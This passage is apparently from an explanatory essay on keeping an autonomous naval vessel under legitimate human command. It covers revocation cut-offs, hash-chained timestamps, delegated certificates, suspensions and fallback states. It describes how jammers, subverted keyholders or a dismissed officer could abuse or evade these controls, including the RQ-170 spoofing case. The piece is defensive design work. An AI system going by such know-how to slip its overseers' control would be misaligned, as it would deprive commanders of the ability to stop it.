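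A stamp also does not show who used the key. If a thief copied the key on day 6 and the navy revoked it on day 10, an order stamped on day 8 may be the thief's. For such cases, the internet's certificate standard lets an issuer record an "invalidity date", the date when the key may first have been compromised, which can be earlier than the revocation date. A navy could put a similar date in each revocation and have the vessel reject every order stamped after it.

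The operator of the timestamping service could also backdate an order to help someone. A common defence is to include in each stamp a hash of the previous one and to publish the latest hash every day. Inserting a false stamp dated a week ago would then mean changing every later stamp, and their hashes would no longer match the published ones. Investigators could check this afterwards, though the vessel couldn't at sea.

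If the officer retired routinely, the vessel should probably still obey the genuine 10:00 order, since the officer had the authority to give it and other ships may already be relying on it. If the navy dismissed the officer for giving dangerous orders, the 10:00 order may be the reason for the dismissal. The keyholders know why the officer left, so they should choose the cut-off when they sign the revocation.

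### Standing orders that are half complete

The same cut-off can settle what happens to standing orders. Suppose the officer ordered the vessel to patrol area A on day 3, and an order on day 8 moved it to area B. On day 10 the navy finds that someone stole the key on day 6, so it sends a revocation with a cut-off at the start of day 6. The vessel should drop the day 8 order and return to area A, which it can do only if it has kept the earlier order. If the navy had simply dismissed the officer at noon on day 10, both orders would predate the cut-off and the vessel would stay in area B.

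Stopping at once is sometimes the most dangerous choice, for example when the vessel is towing a damaged ship or crossing a busy shipping lane. Its designers can mark safe stopping points in each task, so that a revocation takes effect at the next one. For weapons, a revocation should take effect at once, so the vessel should check the commander's authority immediately before each launch, even if it accepted the order to attack an hour earlier. If the link is jammed, this check can change the outcome only if a lease has expired or a boat has brought news of a revocation in the meantime.

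### Authority that the commander passed on

The officer may have signed a certificate that lets a deputy steer the vessel at night. Whether the deputy's authority should end with the officer's depends on the reason for the revocation, according to Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*. If an employee moves to another job, it makes sense to keep the permissions she granted. If she abused her position, it makes sense to delete them. They build on an earlier classification by Hagström and colleagues, which separates three choices:

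- **Propagation:** a local revocation affects only the officer, while a global one also affects everyone who got authority from the officer.
- **Dominance:** a weak revocation leaves any authority that the officer received from somebody else, such as a second admiral. A strong one overrides it.
- **Resilience:** after a non-resilient revocation, another person can grant the officer the same authority again. A resilient one blocks new grants until someone lifts it.

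Revocation in a certificate chain is global by default, meaning that once the vessel rejects the officer's certificate, it also rejects any certificate the officer signed. To preserve the deputy's authority, headquarters has to issue the deputy a new certificate, which the deputy can send with the next order. This default is right for a dismissed officer, who may have secretly certified an accomplice. But the revocation has no effect until it reaches the vessel, so a certificate signed by the officer should never outlast the officer's own lease.

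Cramer and Casini found that the older scheme's results could depend on timing. In their example, user A authorises both B and C. B then plans to authorise C as well, while A plans a strong, global deletion of B's rights. If the deletion comes first, C keeps its access. If B authorises C first, the deletion removes C's access, even though A had authorised C directly.

At sea, an officer who expected to be dismissed could sign certificates for every loyal colleague, so that revoking the officer removed them too. Vessels that received the messages in different orders would also disagree about who was in command. A vessel can avoid both problems by continuing to recognise anyone who still has a chain of certificates to a root key without going through the revoked officer.

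Cramer and Casini's most relevant example for a coup involves a revoker who turns out to be untrustworthy. Suppose headquarters gives a security chief the power of strong revocation, and the chief deletes a loyal officer's authority. Headquarters then discovers the plot and removes the chief. Under the older scheme, the officer still has no authority, because the deletion left no record to reverse, and someone has to grant it again. Cramer and Casini would record the chief's act as a negative authorisation, which stops having effect when the chief loses the power to revoke. The officer's authority then returns automatically. This is the only case in which they let a revocation leave someone with more rights than before.

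If revoking a security chief's credentials also cancelled the revocations that chief had made, one message would restore every officer the chief had wrongly removed. This is attractive for a vessel that is rarely in contact. But plotters could revoke an honest chief to bring back every officer that chief had rightly dismissed. Removing someone who has the power to revoke should therefore take more signatures than removing a commander.

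### Suspension or permanent revocation

A stolen key should never come back into use, because nobody can make it secret again. An officer's authority may need to be restored, because an investigation may clear the officer or a court may rule that the dismissal was unlawful. The navy can therefore revoke keys permanently but suspend people. An officer who returns to duty gets a new key and a new certificate, and can send the certificate with the first new order.

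The internet's certificate standard includes a temporary status, called "hold", that an issuer can later lift, but the common rules for web certificates forbid it. A hold is awkward for a disconnected system, which may not know that headquarters has lifted it. An attacker could also save a genuine message that lifted one hold and replay it during the next, unless each message identifies the hold it ends.

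Suspension is most useful as a fast first step. One keyholder could suspend the officer for 24 hours, and three together could then make the removal permanent. A single subverted keyholder could remove a loyal officer for a day, which is bad but usually recoverable. If each keyholder can do this only once per mission, two subverted keyholders could cause at most two days of suspension between them.

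Jamming makes it difficult to decide how a suspension should end. Suppose one keyholder rightly suspends an officer, and the officer starts jamming after the vessel receives the suspension but before the other signatures arrive. If authority returns automatically after 24 hours, the officer only has to wait. If it returns only with a fresh message from headquarters, a subverted keyholder and a jammer can together remove a loyal commander for the rest of the mission. The vessel can't tell these cases apart, just as it couldn't tell what silence meant. It should wait for the fresh message before restoring authority over weapons, but it could let authority over course changes return automatically.

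### What the vessel should do without a commander

If the officer's authority ends before a successor makes contact, the vessel needs a fallback state, which its designers must choose before departure.

| Fallback state | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Return to port | Gets the vessel back under physical control, with new keys | Leaves its post; the route is predictable; the wrong people may hold the port |
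| Hold position | Friendly ships know where to find it | So does an enemy; it uses fuel and may be a hazard to shipping |
| Disarm | Prevents the use of its weapons under a false order | Lets an enemy disarm a fleet by jamming it; an unarmed vessel is easier to capture |
| Continue a defensive task | Jamming does not remove the protection it gives | It may use force with nobody able to stop it, perhaps on outdated instructions |

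An enemy can take advantage of a machine that returns to port when it loses contact, even though this sounds like the safest option. Many civilian drones do something similar when they lose their signal. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's communications so that it would try to fly home, then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran. US officials blamed a malfunction. Even if the engineer's account is untrue, an attacker who knows a machine's fallback can plan around it.

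Disarming can mean locking the weapons until a signed message arrives or disabling them until a technician repairs them. Locking is a much better response to silence alone, because disabling the weapons would let anyone with a jammer do lasting damage to the fleet. Disabling them is easier to justify if people are boarding the vessel.

Continuing a defensive task has the strongest military case but the weakest legal basis. Directive 3000.09 does not require its senior review for some systems that defend uncrewed vessels, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment, not people. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised system as one designed to let operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, but operators cannot intervene when the vessel is jammed. A narrow rule, such as firing only at incoming missiles, would be easier to justify than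 letting the vessel guard an area against anything that enters it.

The choice should also depend on whether the vessel has received a revocation or has only heard nothing. On the invented figures used earlier, about 98 in 100 long silences involve no revocation, so a lapse calls for a mild response that the vessel can easily reverse. A verified revocation is strong evidence that something is wrong with the officer's orders, and justifies dropping any issued after the cut-off.

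After a lapse, the patrol vessel could sensibly lock all weapons except defences against incoming missiles and continue its patrol until the course lease also ends. It would then go to a waiting area at sea, whose location headquarters had loaded before departure and kept from the officer, and head for port only when its fuel ran low. In a coup, whoever had seized the harbour might take control of a vessel that went straight home. Waiting at sea gives the keyholders time to establish who is entitled to command the vessel and to send a boat with the new certificate.
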